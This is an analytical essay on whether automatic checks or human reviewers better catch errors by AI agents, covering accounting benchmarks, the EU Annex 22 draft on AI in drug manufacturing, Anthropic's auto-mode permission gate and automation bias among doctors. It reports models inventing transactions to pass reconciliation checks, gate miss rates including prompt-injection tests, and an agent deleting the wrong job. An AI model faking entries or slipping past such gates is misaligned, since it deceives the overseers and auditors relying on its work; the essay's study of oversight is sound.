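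| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in nearly half of the cases, but it usually failed to add them up correctly. A company can fix this without a better model by having ledger software calculate the balance sheet from the model's entries. This also affects which model to choose, because the best performer changes from GPT-5 when the models add up their own entries to Gemini 3 Flash when the software does it.

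The ledger can't correct the entries. Even when the program did the adding, Gemini 3 Flash produced a wrong balance sheet in about 45% of cases. In a smaller set of 143 records, it cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose account and amount were right. An auditor who followed one of these references might open an invoice for a different purchase. Stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced these errors by only 1.4 percentage points. Giving the model only the relevant documents reduced them by 26.4 points, so the main difficulty was choosing among documents.

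Tumpati and colleagues then used the ledger to help models correct their own work. If a model reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300, the program reported the $2,800 difference and allowed one revision. It never revealed the right answer. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models. In 45 cases where Gemini 3 Flash had good entries but a wrong balance sheet, one revision fixed 84.4%, while picking the best of three separate attempts fixed 28.9%.

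But the same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictory documents. Detection fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 17 for Qwen 3 235B and by 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the drop for Gemini could be chance. In one contradictory set, a business charges a customer no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate, although a notice gives California's rate as 8.25%. The model should stop and report this. A model that receives a message about unequal totals works on the totals instead, and may produce accounts that balance from documents that can't all be right. A company could reduce this risk by checking the documents for contradictions first and sending feedback about totals only if it finds none.

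The documents in *FinBalance* were clean and the models were not the strongest available, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real office. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 160 tasks written by accounting experts. Claude Fable 5 did best on reconciliation, meeting 59.4% of the experts' criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of all the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model.

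Benchek and colleagues also tried a harness with fixed checks that blocked repeated tool calls and tested whether each tool request had the right form. Scores rose by an average of only 1.2 points. Most of the failures they examined in the three best models were reasoning errors, which a check on form doesn't catch. The ledger program helped far more because it worked on the amounts.

### When an agent makes the numbers agree

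An agent can also satisfy a check dishonestly. In the June reconciliation, it could add $23,160 to cash and record it as other income. The closing balances would then agree, but the supplier's payment would still be wrong. Human bookkeepers do this too, and accountants call such an entry a plug.

AccountingBench, a test that the New York research group Penrose published in July 2025, is the best-known evidence that models may do the same. Models from that time had to close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, month by month. Public Accountant reports that after the first month, the strongest models were usually within 1% of the human accountants' balances. Later, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

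The models nevertheless kept passing Penrose's reconciliation checks. Readers' quotations from Penrose's results page appear on frontpage, a copy of the programmers' forum Hacker News. Penrose explained that a model could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". It added that its instructions had explicitly forbidden this, and that the models lost sight of the instructions in their effort to move forward. This strongly implies that some models did invent or misuse transactions. The quoted passages don't give a count or name the models, and newer models may behave differently.

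The result is a serious objection to a check that an agent can satisfy by itself, but a much weaker objection to a check against a separate record. A line-by-line match against the bank statement would reject the $23,160, because the statement shows no such receipt. A company can also block any entry in the cash account that has no matching bank line, apart from listed exceptions such as late deposits. Unlike an instruction not to invent transactions, this rule does not depend on the model following it.

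The same protection is harder to build where no money has moved. If an agent invents a sale on credit, revenue and unpaid customer bills both rise, and the bank statement can't show that the sale is fake. The company needs another outside record, such as proof of delivery or the customer's confirmation. Some figures have no such record. An estimate of how many customers will never pay, for example, is a judgement about the future, and a program can test only whether someone calculated it consistently.

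In the tests by Benchek and colleagues, models also did worst on the category that includes many such figures. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria for supporting schedules and accruals (costs a company records before paying them). So fixed rules help least in an area where agents make many of their mistakes.

### Citations and doses

Medicine and law have their own separate records, such as drug references and databases of court decisions. A program can check a legal citation by looking up its volume and page number and comparing the names, court and year with the database. It can then search the judgment for each quotation and check whether a later court overturned the decision. In *Farris*, searching for the quotations would have exposed the three invented ones, but not the two misstated rulings.

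An exact quotation from a real judgment can mislead. Judges often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. If an agent quotes that passage as the court's view, the quotation passes every automatic test because the case exists and the words match. A lawyer would have to read the next few paragraphs to find the problem. Automatic tests also need a database that is free of the error, and Westlaw and Lexis briefly contained it after *Mata*.

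A dose check compares a prescription with limits for the drug, and sometimes for the patient's age and weight. Suppose an agent prescribes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. This is a normal dose, so the prescription passes even if the patient has severe kidney disease and must not take metformin. A rule that also checked the latest kidney test would stop the prescription if the record contained a result showing severe disease. If the patient had never had the test, the program could at most report that it was missing.

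Range checks also fail when the agent has chosen the wrong drug. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, and 25 mg is an ordinary dose of either. An agent that confuses the names can produce a prescription that is well within range. Requiring a diagnosis that matches the drug would catch many of these errors, but it would miss a drug that fits the diagnosis and is still wrong for the patient, for example because the patient reacted badly to it years ago at another hospital.

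Supporters of fixed rules can accept all of this, because they claim only that rules should settle the questions that rules can settle. The benefit then depends on how much work is left for people. In a ledger, rules can save people a lot of time. Suppose a program matches 97% of a month's 20,000 entries to a bank line or an invoice. An accountant who spends three minutes on each of the other 600 needs 30 hours, instead of the 1,000 she would need to check every entry. If she has 50 hours, she can spend the other 20 checking a sample of 400 matched entries for payments filed under the wrong account.

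Lawyers save much less, because they still have to read the relevant parts of every judgment they cite. Pharmacists fall in between. The program can check every prescription against its limits and the patient's recorded allergies, which leaves the pharmacist more time to ask about whatever the record doesn't contain.

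## The view that generative models should stay out of critical steps

Fixed rules can only check what an agent has already produced, and they leave some errors for a person to find. A stricter view is that generative models should be kept out of any step where an error could do serious harm. In accounting, a language model could then draft commentary on the month's results but not post entries to the ledger.

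The clearest official text for this view concerns medicines. Drug factories have to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to keep every batch safe and of consistent quality. In July 2025, European regulators published *Annex 22*, a six-page draft on AI for these rules. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, worked on the draft with inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The annex would add to Annex 11, which covers computer systems in general. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that factories outside Europe also have to meet EU standards if they export there.

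### What the draft allows

The draft allows a model trained on data to be used in critical applications if it stays fixed during use and always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a vial-inspection model could qualify if a company trained it on pictures of sound and cracked vials, then froze and tested it, so that the same picture always got the same verdict. According to *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, such models can reject fewer good products than older inspection software.

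The draft lists three kinds of model that "should not be used in critical GMP applications": models that keep learning during use, models that may give different outputs for identical inputs, and generative AI, including large language models (LLMs). It doesn't mention agents, but an agent built on an LLM is generative, as Drapeau points out, so the exclusion covers it.

The draft calls an application critical if it has a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, but it doesn't explain what makes an impact direct, and many real tasks are hard to classify. Suppose a batch was too warm for an hour. Factories call such a departure from procedure a deviation, and someone has to decide how serious it was. An LLM that makes this decision is critical. One that only summarises similar deviations from past years probably isn't, but if it leaves out the one batch that had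 to be destroyed, the investigator may reach the wrong decision.

Under the draft, companies may use generative AI in non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for making sure that its output suits the purpose. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should describe what that person is responsible for, monitor how consistently they perform, and keep records of the process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output.

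### Why validation suits fixed models

Drug companies have to validate their processes by showing, with documented tests, that they work as intended under defined conditions. Drapeau, who has run tests of sterile manufacturing for much of his career, describes validation as a claim about continuity. Tests from March are evidence about October's production only if the system is still sufficiently like the one tested. The draft gives almost no reasons for excluding LLMs, but its requirements for the permitted models suggest the reasoning, because LLMs have difficulty meeting nearly all of them.

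Repeatability is the most obvious difficulty, because an LLM normally picks each word partly at random. Suppose it misjudges a certain kind of deviation one time in 20. A test that includes the case once will probably miss the problem, yet the model would get about 15 wrong in a year with 300 such deviations. Running the case 60 times would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error, but the company would have to do this for every kind of case. A fixed model needs only one run per case, and an investigator can reproduce any failure exactly.

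This difficulty is smaller than it looks, because a company that runs an LLM on its own computers can freeze the model and turn off random sampling, after which the output varies little or not at all. The draft makes no exception for such a model. Even with this setup, a small change in the input's wording can change the answer, so success with one report is weak evidence that the model will handle the next one correctly.

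The draft also requires test data that nobody used to develop or train the model, because a model trained on the answers may just repeat them. Drapeau calls this independence unprovable, since the buyer of an LLM usually can't inspect its training text. That slightly overstates the problem, because the draft accepts test data collected after training ends. A factory could use its own deviation reports from the months after the model's release, but it would need to know exactly which version it was testing and when that version's training ended.

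During testing, companies should also record which features of the input led to each decision. A heat map can show whether the vial model reacted to the crack or to a reflection on the glass. An LLM can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Drapeau thinks a plausible explanation can be worse than none if it makes a regulator more confident than the evidence justifies.

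Confidence scores raise a similar problem. Under the draft, a company should consider having the model abstain when its confidence is very low. This works only if the scores match how often the model is right, so that about 900 of 1,000 verdicts with 90% confidence are correct. The probabilities inside an LLM measure how likely a piece of text is, not whether it is true. An LLM asked how to store a vaccine might give 2–8 °C with high probability because that is the usual range, even if this vaccine has to stay frozen. A company could add a separate reliability score, but it would have to show that the score works on the company's own documents.

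Even a good test result may not hold after the model changes, so the company has to assess every change and decide whether to test again. A vendor that runs an LLM over the internet may alter the model, its instructions or its safety filters without the customer noticing. The effect can be large. In Panda's accounting test, two newer Claude models flagged every correct statement when using a checklist that an older Claude model had applied without error.

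These are good reasons to doubt that a company can validate a rented LLM in the traditional way, but they don't show that LLMs make more errors than the people they would replace.

### Whether the rule should follow risk

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments. Many respondents opposed banning particular technologies and wanted the rule to depend on intended use, controls and oversight, according to an industry conference report in *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026).

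The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical when risk is a matter of degree. It pointed to international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. ISPE wanted regulators to allow any kind of model, including LLMs, in critical uses if a company evaluates it rigorously and justifies its use based on risk. It also objected to the clause about reviewing every output and suggested a form of automatic gating instead.

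Other objections were commercial. LifeFactFuture, a Finnish life-sciences consortium, opposed "black and white categorical bans" in *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22* because they would disadvantage European firms against American ones. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether an LLM is safe in a critical step.

US regulators have relied on human review rather than excluding AI from critical steps. In April 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI to write product specifications and production records. Under the letter, quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an authorised member of the firm's quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. According to the article, the FDA has not made clear how thorough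 this review must be.

Defenders of the European exclusion can reply that a rule based on risk requires estimating how often the system fails and how likely someone is to notice. A company can't estimate either well if it can't rely on the confidence scores or detect the vendor's changes. This argument is strong for an LLM that a vendor controls, but much weaker for one that the company has frozen and tested extensively on its own records. A ban is also easier for an inspector to enforce than a judgement about risk, although the draft loses some of this advantage by leaving "direct impact" undefined.

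### Repeatable answers can be wrong

A model can also make the same mistake every time. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used an AI tool to propose a severity rating for each deviation, and the company's quality team approved each one. The tool's training data came from a sterile manufacturing site, and it relied on words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where those words were absent, it rated every deviation low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible, and staff noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results.

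The objection is right that repeatable output isn't necessarily correct, and identical outputs for identical inputs would not have prevented the problem at the packaging site. But the draft also requires a company to define which inputs the model is for, test it separately on relevant subgroups such as individual sites, and monitor whether new inputs still fit that definition. These steps could well have exposed the problem.

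In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice*, an opinion piece on ISPE's blog, Klimas points out that trained people don't always give identical answers either. Factories manage this by testing staff on known cases, monitoring them and retesting them. Klimas would do the same with AI, on top of ordinary software validation.

His precedent is the inspection of sterile products, where the same person may reject a container on one pass and accept it on the next. In a procedure called Knapp testing, inspectors examine a set of containers repeatedly to establish how often they reject each one. A company can then automate the inspection if the machine does at least as well. For example, if people reject a vial with a tiny glass fragment 80% of the time, the machine should reject such vials at least that often.

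The precedent shows that regulators accept imperfect methods with known error rates, but it doesn't quite support variable models. A machine may give different results for the same vial on two passes because the fragment has moved and the camera takes a different picture. A fixed model gives the same result for the same picture, so the draft already permits it. Klimas also concedes that AI failures can be more abrupt and systemic than human ones, because a flawed model can affect every site that uses it, while a tired inspector may affect one shift. He accepts that some decisions, such as the irreversible release of a batch, may have to stay off-limits to AI.

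### Checks that the exclusion could give up

Excluding an LLM may let errors through if it would have caught mistakes that people miss. IFPMA claims that AI can do repetitive tasks more accurately, but gives no figures. Visual inspection, which it gives as an example, doesn't need an LLM, and drafting reports under human supervision would often count as non-critical. Calling the draft a "ban" therefore overstates how much it rules out.

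The loss could still be real for checks that depend on reading free text. For example, an operator's note might mention a filter change halfway through a batch, while the official form lists one filter throughout. A fixed rule that compares numbers would miss the conflict, but an LLM might notice it. If a person misses 20% of such errors and an LLM catches half of those, the share that escapes falls to 10%. But if the person relies on the LLM and starts missing 40%, and the LLM still catches half, the share returns to 20%. IFPMA itself warns of automation bias, which it thinks may be more common when the output seems human.

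A sensible compromise would be to let an LLM raise an extra alarm but never cancel one or release a batch. Its errors would then cause delays, but it could not directly approve anything unsafe. The draft does not make this distinction explicitly.

Both sides need to know how well people do the work now. Under the draft, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company whose staff classify 96% of deviations correctly could not accept a model that scores 94%. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes. Without that number, nobody can tell whether excluding an LLM leads to fewer errors or more.

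Drapeau would test the person and the model together. He compares this with a media fill, in which workers run a sterile process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, and the result depends on the room, the equipment and the workers together. A company could test whether a particular reviewer, using a particular version of an LLM for one task, notices an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. A new version, task or reviewer would require a new assessment. This is a promising way to permit some uses, but the proposal does not show that reviewers would pass.

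### EMA's reconsideration

In May 2026, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, told O'Connell (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafters had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model's outputs are fixed or variable to how the model affects quality and safety and how to reduce the risk.

EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July, with an open session for experts planned for the first day and a closed review by the drafting group for the second. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* page, EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails (controls that block or contain bad output) can stop invented data and wrong recommendations, and how they can remain effective when the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions would be unsafe to give to these models even with guardrails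 and human oversight combined. These questions leave open both a partial relaxation and a continued ban for some uses.

The open day gave industry a large role. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns each of the six topics to a speaker from an industry or professional association. EMA also invited academics and other regulators.

Before the workshop, GMP Publishing's trade news item *Annex 22* described EMA as "reassessing" the exclusion. EMA itself said, more cautiously, that it was "still considering" the consultation results and expected the workshop to produce a report.

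In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final version of Annex 22 by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the date. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. The exclusion is therefore not yet binding, and EMA may change it.

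## Whether people or automatic gates catch more errors

The European draft makes trained staff responsible for what a language model writes in a drug factory, and courts hold lawyers responsible in a similar way. Both rules rely on reviewers usually noticing a machine's errors, but experiments with coding agents and with doctors suggest that people often miss them. An automatic gate can be far better than people at stopping plainly dangerous actions, though it does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. A good record of stopping dangerous actions is also weak evidence that software can find a wrong figure or diagnosis.

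### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To compare people with its own gate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In a purpose-built environment, they had to answer an agent's permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command was harmless. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

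Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode. The testers caught 143 of them (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

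Using the gate and these reviewers together would cut the number of escaped commands to 110, down from 910 with the reviewers alone but only from 116 with the gate alone.

Testers were more likely to miss the commands that auto mode also missed. They rejected 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A firm that assumed the two made errors independently would have expected testers to catch about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught 6.

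The benefit of a gate depends heavily on what happens after it recognises a danger. If auto mode had sent the 937 commands it blocked to the testers instead, and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137. The other 800 would have gone ahead with a human approval on record. A warning would probably have made some testers look harder, so the real result should be better. Still, a firm that escalates everything the gate flags to an inattentive reviewer can lose most of the benefit of a good gate.

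Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% even early in a session.

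Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also had nothing at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and no client was waiting for it. A lawyer who could lose a licence would probably read more carefully. But even if people with more at stake caught four times as many commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still far below auto mode's rate.

The task is a more serious limit because the danger was visible in the command, so a tester with enough technical knowledge could recognise it without opening another document. A reviewer could not have spotted the swapped digits in the $41,500 journal entry from the entry alone. The study measured action gating, not content checking, and no tester was a professional signing a filing.

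Anthropic's article also gives no false-alarm rate for this study. A reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, so a catch rate means little without knowing how many harmless commands the reviewer also blocked. Anthropic had measured false alarms for auto mode a few months earlier, on different data.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real use, where people, unlike testers, had a stake in the outcome. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file that the user could restore scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's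 entire source code scored 10. The second scale was included so that a deletion the user had ordered would not count against the agent.

Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

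This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode. Users who keep manual approval, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, may be doing more dangerous work, so their sessions could contain more serious harm even if they review well.

The percentages also refer to flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 1 in 30 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.080% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differed this way, but an outsider can't rule it out without knowing them.

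### Why auto mode's miss rate runs from 6% to 81%

The 11% that auto mode missed in the tester study is one of several published miss rates, which vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode's two steps together on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode missed nine of them, which gives the 17% miss rate. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

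At those two rates, if 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the gate stops about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who examined every blocked action would read 57 instead of 10,000, but the other three dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone looking at them.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which doesn't clearly conflict with the 11%. Anthropic also collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the 52 exclude actions that nobody noticed. Those actions may also be the hardest for a gate to catch.

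In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on AmPermBench, their independent benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

At the other extreme, some tests use invented attacks. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve the gate. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

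| What auto mode had to catch | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11.0% |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 17% |
| Dangerous actions in ambiguous AmPermBench tasks | 81.0% |

The rows differ mainly in whether the danger is visible in the command itself. A command that sends passwords to an unknown website is dangerous under almost any instructions, so the gate can detect it from the command alone. With other commands, the danger depends on what the user meant. In an incident at Anthropic, someone told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name from a list and tried to delete it. Deleting a job is routine, but this one could have belonged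 to a colleague.

In AmPermBench's tasks, the user's goal is clear, but the instructions leave open which files or systems the agent should change, how far the effects may spread, or how much risk is acceptable. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict the 17% figure.

Anthropic saw the same weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

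A firm's own miss rate would therefore depend on how clearly its staff write instructions. If one in ten dangerous actions came from an ambiguous task like those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled the commands in the tester study, auto mode would miss 0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 18%. If half came from ambiguous tasks, it would miss 46%. Accounting offices produce many ambiguous instructions. For example, "Clear the suspense account" (an account for items not yet classified) could mean investigating each item or writing off the balance.

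Whoever gave the instruction knows what they meant, which may give them an advantage here that the tester study couldn't measure. Ji and colleagues compared the gate with a set of correct answers, not with human reviewers, so their result doesn't show that people would have done better. The result also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the gate since.

A test with no failures can also be weak evidence that a gate works. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent would read, such as web pages. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the gate had almost nothing to catch.

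### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments come closer to content checking, because the reviewer has to decide whether a suggested diagnosis is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

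| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist given wrong suggestions for 12 mammograms would rate only two or three of them correctly, and a very experienced one would rate five or six correctly. All the radiologists could see the images, so they had the information they needed.

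The drop somewhat overstates the harm because it is measured against performance with correct advice rather than with no advice, and correct advice may already have raised the figures of about 80%. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes another simulated study that suggests wrong advice does harm, since it pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline.

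In the mammography study, an unusually high share of the later suggestions, 30%, were wrong. A product with that error rate would soon lose its users' trust in a clinic. A better product would make fewer errors, but its users might also become less likely to notice them, so the figure for experts could fall below 45.5%.

Other results differ on how much experience protects a reader from wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had a false AI warning of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false warning. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The groups were small, but the result suggests that experts can ignore a bad suggestion at least in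 some tasks. But according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable, and experts were affected too.

None of these studies involved the kind of text that agents write. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

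*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who received unaltered model recommendations with physicians whose recommendations included errors. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with errors.

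These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it must have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. That is much better than the radiologists did, but one reason may be that not everyone saw the bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The others could have chosen the right diagnosis without catching any error.

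GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less than usual here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer errors of its own, and doctors might trust it more. The problem hasn't disappeared with newer models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 scored 7.6 points higher when its recommendations came with cues about its accuracy.

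### A trial in which AI reduced doctors' errors

There is also good evidence for the opposite view. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited diseases of the heart muscle, which general cardiologists often refer to a specialist. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case, one with AMIE and one without. Both could look at the original scans and test data. Specialists then judged the two assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE.

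Doctors made clinically significant errors in 13.1% of their assessments with AMIE and 24.3% without it (14 cases against 26). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it. Doctors therefore made about half as many clinically significant errors with AMIE, even though the system itself makes mistakes.

In seven cases (6.5%), the cardiologist reported that AMIE had made a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described excess muscle strands in the heart's main pumping chamber that the imaging report didn't mention, but it corrected itself when the cardiologist asked about them. In another case, two tests gave different measurements of how well a patient's heart pumped, and AMIE concluded that one must be wrong. The cardiologists checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment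 between the tests, which AMIE didn't know, so both measurements were right.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee AMIE identify most of its hallucinations. The trial doesn't really establish this, because the count of hallucinations comes from the cardiologists' own reports. If they reported seven serious hallucinations, they caught 70% if AMIE produced ten but 35% if it produced 20, and the published figure would be 6.5% either way. Some of the 14 serious errors in the assisted assessments may have started as hallucinations that a cardiologist accepted.

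The trial and the mammography study are easier to reconcile than they look. If a share *e* of the AI's suggestions is wrong, a reader's overall accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*,

where *a* is the reader's accuracy when the suggestion is right and *b* is the accuracy when it is wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, *a* was 82.3% and *b* was 45.5%. With 2% of suggestions wrong, their overall accuracy would be 81.6%, which is hardly any lower than with a perfect adviser. Yet they would still give the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

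AMIE did well on overall accuracy, which is the right measure for a hospital that wants better care on average. The AMIE trial didn't measure *b*, which an office needs to know if it relies on its reviewers to stop every error. The researchers consider it premature to let such systems work without a doctor.

Reviewers can also make correct work worse. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. One explanation it gives is that people often override software's advice even when they know the software is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most.

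When errors are rare, a reviewer can add more errors than he removes. In the earlier batch of 1,000 reconciliations with 20 errors, a reviewer who examines every item and catches 80% of the errors removes 16. If he also wrongly changes 2% of the 980 correct items, he adds about 20, so the batch ends up with about 24 errors. This is a reason to let reviewers hold a doubtful item and ask for evidence, but not overwrite it on a hunch.

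### Lawyers, accountants and auditors

None of these experiments measured how many errors lawyers, accountants or auditors catch when they check an agent's work. The court cases don't supply the number either, because courts never see the errors that lawyers catch before filing.

The clinical results are a rough guide at best, because some legal and accounting checks are much more definite than reading a mammogram. A lawyer can settle whether a cited case exists by looking it up. Deciding whether a real judgment supports an argument is closer to what the radiologists did, because the lawyer has to interpret the source after already reading one interpretation in the brief.

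*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify independently, which is probably true outside medicine too. For an accountant, the swapped digits in a journal entry should then be among the easier errors to catch, because she can check the entry against one invoice. Errors in an estimate of how many customers will never pay should be among the harder ones, because the estimate takes hours to rebuild and no document contains the right answer. The accountant may have useful information that the agent lacks, such as that a large customer is about to close. But if she behaves like the clinicians, she is also most likely to accept the agent's figure for this kind of estimate.

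## What separates a real review from a rubber stamp

An accountant who accepts an agent's estimate because rebuilding it would take hours has signed for it without reviewing it. Requiring a qualified person to check every output works only if offices can prevent this, and supporters of automatic gating doubt that they can. A well-documented dispute over approval without review comes from US health insurance. It involved a list of rules and doctors who had to sign, but no language model.

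### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. Cigna pays matching claims automatically. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so mismatches go to a doctor. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

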